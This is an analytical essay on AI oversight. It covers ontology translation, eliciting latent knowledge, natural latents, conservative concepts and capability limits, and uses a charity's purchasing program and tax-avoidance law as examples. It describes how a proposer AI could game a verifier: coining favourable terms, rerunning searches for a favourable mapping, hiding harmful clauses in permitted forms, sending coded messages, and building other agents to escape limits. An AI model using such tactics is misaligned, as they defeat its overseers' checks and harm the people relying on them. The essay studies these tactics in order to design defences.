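The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, shows that two hypotheses can fit every known case equally well and still disagree about new ones. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

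Examining more emeralds before t would not help, because each new green one fits both hypotheses. Anyone can also define infinitely many words like "grue", each with its own prediction.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with, so mentioning a time is not enough reason to reject "grue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". The two languages have the same form, so we cannot tell from their form which words are right for making predictions.

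A proposer can do the same with costs. Suppose its bridge sets a contract's cost at whatever the charity pays under it, except that a standby costs £0. This rule fits every ordinary purchase. If the trustees object to the exception, the proposer can coin the word "outlay" for its own measure. "Payment" then equals outlay except for standbys, so the trustees' measure looks like the one with an exception.

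Goodman's solution was to look at which words people have relied on. They have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and Goodman prefers the hypothesis that uses it when both fit the evidence. This describes how people choose but doesn't prove they choose well. A verifier can still apply the idea by preferring bridges built from terms with a long history of human use. The designers would have to exclude the proposer's own use of a term from that history, since a program could entrench "outlay" by writing it in a million reports overnight.

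Entrenchment cannot decide between the expected amount and the maximum, because people have long used both. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has better entrenched terms, Goodman classes both as nonprojectible and chooses neither. A new concept also has no history of use, although it may inherit some entrenchment from the terms it derives from.

### De Blanc's map between two models

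De Blanc's procedure uses a calculation, rather than habit, to carry a goal over to a new model of the world. Each model has a finite list of states. For every action x, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and another map back, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Either map may spread one state over several. As nearly as possible, they should satisfy

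φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ ≈ T₁^x for every action x, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁.

The condition on T is a version of the commuting square. Predicting the result of x in the new model should give the same result as translating the new state into the old model, predicting the result of x there, and translating back. The condition on A requires both models to predict the same observations. De Blanc also imposes both conditions in the opposite direction, adds up all the mismatches, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

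The procedure ignores the names of states so that a proposer gains nothing by renaming them, but this means names cannot break a tie between translations. Suppose the old model has two identical-looking rooms, A and B, and a single action that moves the agent from one to the other. The new model has rooms X and Y, which look and behave the same way. Matching X to A and Y to B gives a mismatch of zero, and so does matching X to B and Y to A. If the agent's goal is to stand in A, the goal becomes standing in X under the first translation and standing in Y under the second.

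De Blanc's program starts from random maps and makes small improvements until no further change helps. In his corridor example, different starts led to several solutions, and he kept the best of ten runs. In the two-room example, the random start would determine where the map places the agent. A proposer that ran the program could restart it until it produced the favourable map, and could truthfully say that no map scores better.

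De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a whole family of possible models and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. A verifier's designers should also fix their translations in advance, so that the proposer can't choose one after seeing the verdicts. The proposer might still choose which model in the family to use. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

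### Attempts to select the direct translator

In the vault example, the choice between the direct translator, which reports what the predictor has worked out, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, is a tie of a different kind, because the question has a true answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any mapping from the AI system's model of the world to a person's might find the human simulator. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

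Errors in the training answers make this worse. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who supply those answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistake.

The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for ways to make training prefer the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The organisers found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. The table gives five of them.

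| Proposed preference | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The human simulator answers alike for a safe diamond and a theft hidden from the camera | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the video |
| Answers that change gradually | If a thief raises a screen slightly faster, it may vanish from the video, though the theft hardly changes | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
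| Use of few parts of the predictor | The human simulator needs the observations, while the direct translator needs their causes | Sometimes fewer parts are enough to work out what a person will believe than what is true |
| Use of a compressed version of the predictor's state | Compression could remove what the reporter needs to guess a person's beliefs | The compressor may itself simulate the person and keep only the result |
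| Answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides coded messages in answers that nobody can check |

The organisers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be plausible. They were unsure whether the compression counterexample was computationally feasible, and they expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The contest shows that properties such as smoothness or brevity don't reliably identify the truthful translation, but not that these methods would fail in practice.

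Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather. The developers can see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not whether the sun was shining, so they can only reward answers about sunshine according to their own judgement. If that judgement is right throughout training, a system that reports its beliefs about the sunshine may earn the same rewards as one that reports what the developers would conclude. The two systems may give different answers only later, for example when an instrument jams without the developers noticing.

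Under the theorem, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. Friedl and colleagues do not claim that such training usually fails, and the theorem does not rule out strategies that examine how a system works inside. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and then, in use, asks it for the answers that would suit an "ideal" evaluator. This could work well in practice, but a model could extrapolate from poor evaluators to an ideal one in more than one way.

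Better instruments can sometimes settle which translation is right. Astronomers predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and saw the planet within about one degree of the prediction. A fact that people could only infer became one they could check, so it could serve as a reference case. A camera behind the thief's screen would likewise let people check the vault. But no instrument could show the trustees whether to count the expected amount or the maximum.

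### Limiting the kinds of bridge

Designers can reduce ties by allowing only translations of a simple form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers linear translations between an AI system's concepts and a person's, and finds that the ambiguity disappears if the cases the person understands are varied enough.

The charity's problem shows how this works. Let x be the money paid on signing, e the expected amount of later claims and m their maximum. Suppose the designers allow only bridges of the form

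cost = x + βe + γm.

Setting β and γ to 0 counts only money already paid. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 counts the expected amount, e, and setting β to 0 and γ to 1 counts the maximum, m. Ordinary purchases have no later claims, so e and m are both 0 and any values of β and γ fit.

Now suppose the trustees decide how to count two standbys. They count a 10% chance of a £50,000 claim as £50,000, and a 50% chance of a £10,000 claim as £10,000. The expected claim is £5,000 in both cases, which gives

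- 5,000β + 50,000γ = 50,000
- 5,000β + 10,000γ = 10,000.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives γ = 1, and then β = 0. Two decisions are therefore enough to single out the maximum from infinitely many bridges, and it can now be applied to every other standby. This works only because neither equation is a multiple of the other. If the second standby had been a 10% chance of £20,000, counted as £20,000, its equation would have been the first one multiplied by 0.4, and β and γ would have remained undetermined.

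The form also excludes any bridge that makes an exception for one supplier. But there was no evidence that the right measure has this form. Losing £50,000 in one claim might close the charity when five separate losses of £10,000 would not, yet a formula that adds up the maximum claims would give both risks the same value.

### Natural latents

It would be better if some concepts kept their meaning in translation whatever the proposer's own concepts were. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this happens. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same part of the world. Each model contains observables, which both agents can see, and latents, which are that agent's own concepts for explaining the observables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the values of Bob's latents could work out the value of hers.

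The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probabilities for two observables, X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: an agent's latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once its value is known, learning X₁ says nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the value of Alice's latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, but only Alice's must satisfy redundancy. A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. For example, temperature is a natural latent in a gas that is equally warm throughout its container. It satisfies redundancy because you can find it from a small portion of the gas at either end, and mediation because, once you know it, knowing the details of one portion barely helps you predict those of the other.

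Suppose X₁ is the bank's record of a payment and X₂ is the supplier's. Both include the amount, and their other details, such as the bank's reference number and the supplier's choice of ink, are unrelated. The amount is then a natural latent. Bob may use any concepts to think about payments, as long as they explain why the two records agree.

His concepts must then determine the amount. If the payment could be either £100 or £200 in some state of his model, the two records would be independent in that state, by mediation. There would then be some chance that the bank's record showed £100 and the supplier's showed £200. But the records always agree, so there can be no such state.

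Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the bank's record as his latent, since nothing about that record is left to explain once it is known. Alice's concept is then a function of his latent only if the bank's record determines her concept. Bob could equally use the supplier's record, so the supplier's record must determine her concept too. These two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

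This result is encouraging if the verifier is Alice and the proposer is Bob. When the verifier's terms are natural latents, any proposer's model that meets the conditions contains the information needed to compute them, however strange its concepts are. Designers could therefore look for terms that can be inferred from any one of several independent sources.

The guarantee covers what the proposer's model contains, but not what the proposer reports. For example, a predictor may contain the true position of the diamond while its reporter acts as a human simulator. The theorem also proves that a translation exists without giving a way to find it.

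It may also be hard to get the two models to agree on observables, since people use a capable proposer partly because it predicts things they can't. The models only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, though, so the designers can choose familiar observables such as bank records. But the verifier may have no good predictions for the contracts that most need checking.

Harm may also not be a natural latent. If only the supplier knows that it intends to claim, the charity's records don't reveal this, so the redundancy condition fails. The theorem also doesn't help with choosing among the three measures. If both copies of a contract state a 10% chance of a £50,000 claim, the proposer's model contains the probability and the amount, and anyone can compute all three measures from them.

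### An average guarantee and a chosen case

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome carries none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone learns X. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within

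ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

The worked example uses a coin whose bias could be anything from always tails to always heads, with every value equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. It follows from the theorem that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result, and a more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058.

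Most of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose chance of heads is within 0.03 of one half. If a coin is fair, knowing its bias doesn't help predict which side will win. Someone who could choose the coin could therefore pick one with a full bit of uncertainty, even though the average for coins drawn at random is 0.058.

A much smaller average has the same weakness. Suppose the verifier has a yes/no concept, such as "this plan is harmful", and its translation gives the wrong answer in 1 case in 10,000. With p = 0.0001, the conditional entropy is at most

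−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.0013 + 0.0001,

which is just under 0.0015 bits. By most standards this is an excellent translation. But, as with error rates measured on random bridges, the figure means little if the proposer can find the one bad case in 10,000 and submit it every time. An average guarantee would protect the verifier if something other than the proposer chose the plans. Otherwise, the designers need a limit on the error in every case that the proposer can reach.

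### Requiring every fitting bridge to approve

A verifier can also require unanimity among the bridges instead of choosing one. It then accepts a plan p only if S(B(p)) = accept for every allowed bridge B that fits all the reference cases.

With the three bridges from the charity example, the rule refuses the standby with a 10% chance of a claim, because one bridge gives £50,000. It accepts a standby with a 50% chance of an £8,000 claim, which the bridges count as £0, £4,000 and £8,000, all within the £10,000 limit. The rule can therefore accept new kinds of contract without anyone having decided how to measure them.

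If the right bridge is among those allowed, the rule never accepts a plan that fails under it, even if nobody knows which bridge is right. The right bridge fits the reference cases, and the rule rejects any plan that fails under even one allowed bridge that fits them.

Requiring unanimity also removes the proposer's reason to search for bridges, because an additional bridge can only shrink the set of plans that pass.

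One proposal in the ELK contest would suit this rule well. It trains many reporters, each of which sees a different random part of the predictor, in the hope that some will be direct translators. One direct translator would be enough to veto a hidden theft. The Alignment Research Center replied that there might not be any direct translators, because every part that contains enough information for direct translation might also contain enough for the reporter to imitate a person.

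A disagreement between bridges also shows people what they need to decide. Arbital recommends that an AI system ask its programmers about an ambiguity instead of optimising a weighted mixture of the possible meanings. A mixture hides that decision in the choice of weights. With equal weights on the three bridges, the standby with a 10% chance of a claim is valued at about £18,300, and the checker refuses it. With 45% on each of the two lower figures and 10% on the maximum, it is valued at £7,250, and the checker accepts it. If the trustees instead decide that this standby counts as £50,000, that answer becomes a new reference case, which eliminates two of the three bridges.

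### Who decides which bridges count

Unanimity fails if it requires agreement from every possible bridge. For any plan p outside the reference cases, a bridge that fits those cases can be changed in one place so that it translates p as a payment of £50,000. Like "grue", the altered bridge still fits all the known cases, but the verifier rejects p under its translation. The same change works for every new plan, so the verifier will accept nothing outside its reference cases.

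Somebody therefore has to limit the bridges, and small details of the limit can change the verdict. Suppose that, before the trustees have ruled on any standbys, the designers return to the formula x + βe + γm and let β and γ each take any value from 0 to 1. The standby with a 50% chance of an £8,000 claim could then cost at most £4,000 + £8,000 = £12,000, so the verifier refuses it. If the designers also require that β and γ total no more than 1, it could cost at most £8,000, and the verifier accepts it. Both limits allow all three of the original bridges.

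If the proposer sets the limit, it can leave out the bridges that would lead the verifier to reject its plan. The people who set the limit therefore have to be at least as trustworthy as those who wrote the specification, and they should set it before they see the plans. A narrow limit may exclude the right bridge, while a wide one may cause almost every plan to be rejected. Still, they can set one limit for a whole class of contracts instead of having to choose a bridge for each new concept.

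### Extending a concept automatically from finitely many cases

According to one argument, a program probably cannot learn from a finite set of easy cases how to extend a human concept safely. The argument concerns automated ontology identification, a method that trains a reporter on questions that people can answer with certainty. The reporter must be conservative, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, and helpful, meaning it correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

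A method that always met both requirements could feed on its own results:

1. Train a reporter on the easy cases.
2. Add the new cases in which it answers yes. These answers are all correct, because the reporter is conservative.
3. Train another reporter on the larger set, with a new predictor if necessary, and repeat.

As long as a suitable predictor can always be found, this process can stop only when no cases remain. A finite set of answers to easy cases would then have produced correct answers to all the hard cases.

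The argument's proponents find this implausible because extending a concept can depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use ordinary food. Doing the same to a diamond would change nothing its owner cares about. A program that correctly extended both "healthy dog" and "diamond in the vault" would have to treat mirror images differently in the two cases, and it could not have learned to do so from the easy cases. The proponents acknowledge that this does not formally prove impossibility, and they haven't shown that the repeated process would reach every case.

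One critic replied that the argument's assumptions already contain the missing information, because assuming that every case has a correct answer also assumes that somebody has settled how the concept extends. Another pointed out that the argument begins with questions that have clear answers and ends with questions that depend on values. If the set of cases includes questions that depend on values from the start, there is little reason to expect suitable predictors can always be found.

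Another suggestion was that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in difficult cases, so that a planner could keep to plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. The proponents replied that a program must know a lot about people's values to recognise which cases are ambiguous. For instance, moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and a program would need some reason to treat mirroring it differently. A critic accepted that such cases exist but thought that a program could safely answer some others, such as those that follow logically from the easy ones.

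The rule of unanimity supports this more modest position. The rule is conservative if the right bridge is among those allowed, and it is helpful whenever all the fitting bridges approve something new. But the verifier accepts a plan only when every fitting bridge approves it, so adding that verdict to the reference cases eliminates no bridges and allows no further approvals. The rule extends the charity's concept of cost only as far as the trustees' decisions and the designers' limit allow, and those two sources supply the information about what people value.

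## Handling harms that the vocabulary cannot express

Suppose the charity's trustees have met every requirement so far: the checker writes the claim, each new term has a definition, the translation matches what the contract does, and every fitting bridge gives the same answer. The standby whose claim is certain to come on day 31 still passes, because its true description is an empty list of payments. The trustees therefore need another kind of protection.

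| Response | Effect on the day-31 standby | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every description that some harmful act has | Refused | The checker refuses doing nothing as well |
| Permit only listed kinds of act | Refused, unless it passes as a listed kind | New kinds of plan have to wait |
| Require proof that nothing else changes | Approved | Extra proofs that don't cover this harm |
| Limit the program's money, access and time | The program cannot sign it | Plans that need more are lost |
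| Let a judge apply an open-ended test | Refused, if the judge notices the claim | Slow and hard to predict |

### Refusing every description that a harmful act shares

A checker is certain to block a harm it cannot describe if it refuses every description that fits any harmful act. But it can't identify these descriptions itself. Recognizing that an empty list of payments can be dangerous requires considering a claim on day 31, and the checker has no term for that day. A person with a richer vocabulary must therefore write down the true description of each harmful act in the checker's terms and give the checker the resulting list to refuse.

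That list soon includes everything. Let b be a harmless act, such as hiring the printer for £4,000, and let k be the day-31 standby. The charity could do both, and k adds no payment on days 1 to 30, so

v(b and k) = v(b).

Doing both is harmful because the charity will close after the claim. The printer's bill therefore has the same description as a harmful act, and so does any other contract the charity could sign alongside the standby, so the checker has to refuse them all.

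The rule is more useful when the proposer cannot add something hidden to an ordinary act. Suppose each plan for a machine must be exactly one of twelve commands, and the machine's designers know what each command does. If two commands are harmful and three harmless ones share a description with them, the rule blocks those five and allows the other seven.

A commenter on Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* suggests a related idea, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a program must either answer correctly or output "I don't know". This could help with the standby that has a 10% chance of a claim, because the possible bridges disagree about it. It wouldn't help with the day-31 standby, because all the bridges agree on that one.

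### Permitting only listed kinds of act

The trustees could instead list the kinds of contract they permit and refuse everything else. Yudkowsky's version of this approach relies on conservative concepts, which are simple concepts that admit as few things as possible. Arbital introduces them with a number puzzle in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and is more conservative, because it admits only seven numbers. A list of the four known members would be narrower still, but it isn't a simple rule and would never admit a fifth.

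A conservative learner has to prefer the narrower concept even when none of the examples requires it. Commenters on the page ask whether such a learner is just a classifier with a heavy penalty for wrongly accepting something, but the puzzle suggests that the penalty isn't enough. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven answers, so the penalty never applies, however large it is, and a preference for simple rules will then select that concept.

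The approach is therefore promising for harms that nobody has named. In Arbital's main example, an AI system has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. Designers who rely on bans may ban botulinum toxin but forget ricin, or ban both but forget radioactive iodine. The five good burritos contain none of these, so a sufficiently narrow concept based on them may exclude all three. Likewise, none of the charity's past contracts led to a ruinous claim on day 31. A list based on those contracts could exclude standbys even though the trustees had no word for them.

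The concept has to cover the acts themselves. Arbital points out that a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a picture, so the system needs a boundary around burritos, not around images of them. If the charity's checker measured similarity by payments on days 1 to 30, the day-31 standby would look identical to doing nothing, the most familiar act.

A proposer can also present a new concept as an instance of a listed kind. Suppose the trustees permit "paper orders from our usual printer", and the program proposes a £200 paper order with a clause that lets the printer claim £50,000 on day 31. The description "paper order from our usual printer" is still true of this contract. Whoever decides that the contract therefore counts as a permitted order supplies a bridge from the contract to a name on the list.

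The trustees can prevent this by fixing the wording. They could permit only the charity's one-page order form, with blanks for the supplier, quantity and price, so that the program has nowhere to insert a clause. Appel's proof checker can similarly reject unlisted instructions because each permitted instruction is an exact pattern of bits. The blanks need limits too, since an order for 40 tonnes of free scrap paper would fit the form and might make the building unusable. Limiting each blank to the range of past orders would exclude that order. However, the fixed form also excludes useful changes, such as a clause that lets the charity return unused paper.

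Arbital describes a less restrictive approach called conservative planning. The system prefers familiar methods, such as making a burrito by buying and cooking ingredients instead of building it with nanomachines. If the best plan includes an unfamiliar step, the system flags that step for a person to check. The trustees shouldn't rely on the purchasing program to do the flagging, but a simple text comparison could mark every sentence that differs from earlier orders, so that they would have one clause to read instead of ten pages.

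Arbital acknowledges that people may misjudge the steps they check, and that a powerful search might find a dangerous instance inside even a conservative concept. One suggested defence is to treat an act as unusual if it is the only permitted one with some special property that the search is looking for. Arbital warns that this may flag every planned act, because each is special at least in having been planned by the system.

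### Requiring proof that nothing else changes

A rule that limits what a plan may do usually leaves out what it must not disturb. The statement "paying the printer lowers the bank balance by £4,000" does not guarantee that the charity still has its van afterwards. A frame condition is a statement of what an action leaves alone. If x₁ to xₙ are the things a model keeps track of, x′ᵢ is the value of xᵢ after the action, and M is the set of things the action may change, the frame condition is

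x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i not in M.

Writing these out one at a time takes a lot of work. With 50 kinds of contract and 100 variables, where each kind of contract changes two variables, there are 4,900 statements about what stays the same. Researchers call the difficulty of handling them the frame problem, and *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses it for computer procedures. A common shorthand lists the members of M and adds that nothing else changes.

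The trustees could demand a proof of that last statement, but the program could supply a valid one for the day-31 standby, because the payments on each of the 30 days do stay the same. "Nothing else" covers only the n variables indexed by i, and the £50,000 debt is not one of them.

Taking the words literally would not work either, because no plan would pass. Even a phone call to the printer uses electricity and slightly warms the room. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and the checker then needs terms for them.

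Frame conditions do help with things the vocabulary already names. If "the charity owns its van" is one of the variables, the program has to prove that the charity still owns the van, whether the threat is a sale, a loan or a forfeit. The trustees don't have to think of every way they could lose the van, as long as they name it in the vocabulary.

### Limiting money, access and time

A designer can also limit the channels a plan needs to have any effect. Suppose the charity gives the purchasing program a prepaid card holding £10,000 and no authority to sign contracts. If the card cannot go overdrawn, the program can spend at most £10,000, even on schemes that nobody has a word for. It cannot commit the charity to a standby, because that requires a trustee's signature.

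The narrowest useful channel lets a program only choose from a menu. A program that can send only k yes-or-no signals can choose among at most 2ᵏ acts. With three signals it can choose among eight contracts, and the trustees can draft and read all eight beforehand. With 20 signals the menu can have 1,048,576 entries, far too many to read. A larger menu makes the program more useful, but the trustees can inspect a smaller share of it.

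Limits of this kind restrict what passes through a channel, which may be a poor measure of the resulting harm. Cancelling the charity's fire insurance costs nothing, so a spending limit doesn't prevent it. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent got round its 50-kilogram limit by building other agents. Time limits have a similar gap, because switching off the program on day 30 does not cancel a claim on day 31. The trustees would therefore have to limit how long the program's commitments last, for instance by requiring that the charity can cancel any contract without charge.

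Designers may also overlook a channel, as with the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. But a barrier can block routes its builders never thought of. A metal enclosure around that circuit would have kept out most radio signals, even if the builders had installed it for another purpose. It therefore seems safer to block everything and then open a few channels than to close known channels one by one.

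### The economic substance doctrine

If the trustees can't list the harms in advance, they can ask a judge to look for them. American tax law has an open-ended test of this kind. As the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains, courts developed doctrines for denying tax benefits to tax-motivated transactions, even those that meet the literal requirements of the tax code. Preng, Webber and Vasquez trace this one to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a Supreme Court case of 1935. Congress wrote the test into the code in 2010, as section 7701(o). When the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions, which Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* sets out:

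1. The transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from those effects.

A judge who applies this test ignores the tax savings and asks whether anything substantial remains. Lehman's Repo 105 transactions might have done badly on a similar accounting test, since their main purpose was to meet balance-sheet targets. The charity needs the reverse test, in which the judge ignores the payments on days 1 to 30 and asks whether anything dangerous remains. An ordinary paper order would leave only some paper, but the day-31 standby would leave a debt of £50,000.

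The judge has to read the contract itself, because a judge who sees only the checker's description can't detect the day-31 claim either. In reading it, the judge uses concepts such as debt, and many others that nobody has listed, so the vocabulary is no longer fixed. The trustees then rely on a person's judgement as well as on a short program whose rules they can inspect.

The trustees can limit the risk by letting the judge refuse plans that the checker accepts, but never approve plans that the checker refuses. The tax doctrine also works in one direction, since courts use it to deny benefits. If the program deceives a judge who can only refuse plans, the charity is no worse off than with the checker alone, as long as the trustees don't relax their other precautions because they have a judge.

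### Liberty Global and Project Soy

In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to Project Soy, a 2018 restructuring by the telecommunications company Liberty Global. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the plan exploited a gap between the dates on which a 2017 tax law's deduction and its rules on foreign income took effect. The company changed its corporate form and capital structure, sold a subsidiary before the last day of the tax year and claimed the deduction. It was seeking a refund of $110 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026).

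The court denied the $2.4 billion deduction by two votes to one and, the law firm Proskauer reports, imposed a 40% penalty. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get "a benefit not intended by Congress". According to another firm, Steptoe, the majority judged the plan as a whole, even if some steps were basic business transactions to which the doctrine wouldn't ordinarily apply. A whitelist that approves one step at a time could let through a plan built from such steps.

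The case is weaker evidence that judges can recognise an empty transaction because, according to PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026), the company had already agreed that the first three steps neither meaningfully changed its economic position nor served a substantial purpose apart from tax. The parties mainly disputed whether the court should apply the test at all. The statute limits the test to transactions for which the doctrine is "relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the statute.

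The full court refused to rehear the case in August 2026. In her dissent, reproduced in FindLaw's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Eid objects that the majority's reading relies too much on courts and the government to provide clarity. She would decide relevance by how earlier courts applied the doctrine, as the Tax Court did in 2025. The tax expert Bret Wells defended the result, describing Project Soy in Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) as "devoid of economic consequence except for its potential to glitch the tax system".

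Both of them have a point. Wells's description fits what the company conceded, and the court could reject this plan without any legislator having foreseen it. But sixteen years after Congress enacted the test, judges still disagree about when it applies. Taxpayers who guess wrong can face a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the transaction (Tax Controversy 360, *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*, 2022). Liability is strict, so acting in good faith is no defence. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, argues that fair notice requires clear limits on the doctrine. The charity does not owe its purchasing program such notice, but honest suppliers might reasonably want to know which contracts it will refuse.

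Nobody has shown how many abusive plans the doctrine prevents. Crowe reports that the tax authority appears to be using it more often. This could mean that companies are attempting more such plans, or that officials are more willing to raise the doctrine since the authority relaxed its internal approval requirements in 2022. Either way, the increase doesn't measure how many plans companies abandoned because they feared the penalty, which may be the doctrine's main benefit. The threat does not deter everyone, since Liberty Global went ahead with its plan eight years after the statute passed.

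### Rules, standards and the cost of judging each plan

Lawyers call a test like this a standard, because a judge decides much of its content only when applying it to something that has already happened, whereas a rule's content is set in advance. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards.

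Suppose the trustees need 40 hours to write a good rule about standbys, which the checker can then apply in almost no time, while a judge needs two hours for each contract. Writing the rule takes less time overall if there are more than 20 contracts. Asking the judge makes more sense for a kind of contract that the charity sees once a year. If a capable program keeps inventing new kinds, the judge would have to review its contracts constantly, and the trustees would have to make the program wait.

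Kaplow adds that when people can more easily work out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. This is an advantage with people who want to comply, but a proposer selected for getting its plans approved can use the same predictability to search for a description that passes. A judge's verdict is harder to predict, so this search takes more work. Even so, a proposer that submits enough plans to the same judge can learn what persuades that judge, so the trustees should limit its attempts and show the judge any earlier versions that were refused.

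### A procedure for adding terms

When the judge refuses the day-31 standby, the trustees learn that their vocabulary has a gap. They can keep relying on the judge, or they can add a term so that the checker catches the next one. A careful way to do this has four steps:

1. Anyone may propose a term, including the purchasing program and its competitors. They have to present two acts that have the same description, one harmful and one harmless, and a term that distinguishes them. Here the acts are the standby and doing nothing, and the term is "amount owed after day 30".
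2. The trustees decide whether the difference matters. If it does, they write the definition themselves and specify how a clerk can find the amount from a contract. Nobody who gains from a pending plan takes part.
3. The trustees add a condition on the new term and leave the old rule in place.
4. They reopen the earlier approvals that the new term could affect.

The first step can be open to everyone because a proposal doesn't change any verdicts. Access to the second step has to be restricted because the new term can't be fully defined in the old vocabulary.

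For the third step, let n(a) be the value of the new term for an act a, and let N be the new condition. The checker now accepts a only if

S(v(a)) = accept and N(n(a)) = accept.

The old test still applies, so every act that passes the new checker also passes the old one. A badly chosen term may therefore block good plans, but it cannot let through an act that the old rule prohibited. If the trustees want to relax the old rule, for example to allow larger payments when nothing is owed later, they should treat that as a separate decision.

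The fourth step can take the most work. Suppose the charity has approved 200 contracts. For 160 of them, the suppliers have confirmed in writing that neither side owes anything more, and the other 40 are still in force. A clerk has to find the amount owed after day 30 under each of those 40. The checker's records list only payments on days 1 to 30, so the clerk can do this only if the charity has kept the contracts as well as the translations.

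The trustees also have to reopen approvals that cover more than a single contract. They must reread any standard form on their list of permitted kinds, and any proof that "nothing else changes" must cover one more variable. Every bridge must also translate into the new term, and someone has to work out the term's value for each reference case before the trustees can test the bridges again.

A reopened contract may fail the new test after the charity has signed it. The trustees can then put money aside or try to negotiate, but they can't simply withdraw the approval. If they had insisted from the start on the charity's right to cancel any contract without charge, it could still cancel this one after the review.

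### Whether this restarts the cycle of patches

A sceptic can object that the trustees face the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern again, because they are now adding terms one at a time, as they did with bans. Once the checker records the amount owed after day 30, the program can propose a contract that gives away the van. If the trustees then add a term for property, the program can propose a contract that lets a supplier raise money in the charity's name.

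Project Soy suggests that the problem can be worse, because additions can create new gaps. When Congress extended the rules in 2017, it created a mismatch between two parts of the same law, which the company then exploited.

The trustees can slow the cycle by choosing broad terms. "Anything the charity may have to give up, whenever it falls due" covers a claim on day 31, a claim on day 61 and the loss of the van. Such a term is harder for the clerk to apply than "amount owed after day 30" and will cause more disputes about what it includes. Requiring unfamiliar contracts to wait for the judge also stops the program from producing new kinds of contract faster than people can study them.

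The sceptic is probably right that the trustees will never finish adding terms, since no finite list is guaranteed to cover every harm. Whether the charity can tolerate this depends on how much the program can lose before the trustees next review its work. If the most it can lose is £10,000, the charity can survive four such losses and add a term after each one. But if a single contract can lose £50,000, that loss would close the charity before the trustees could add the term that would have prevented it.
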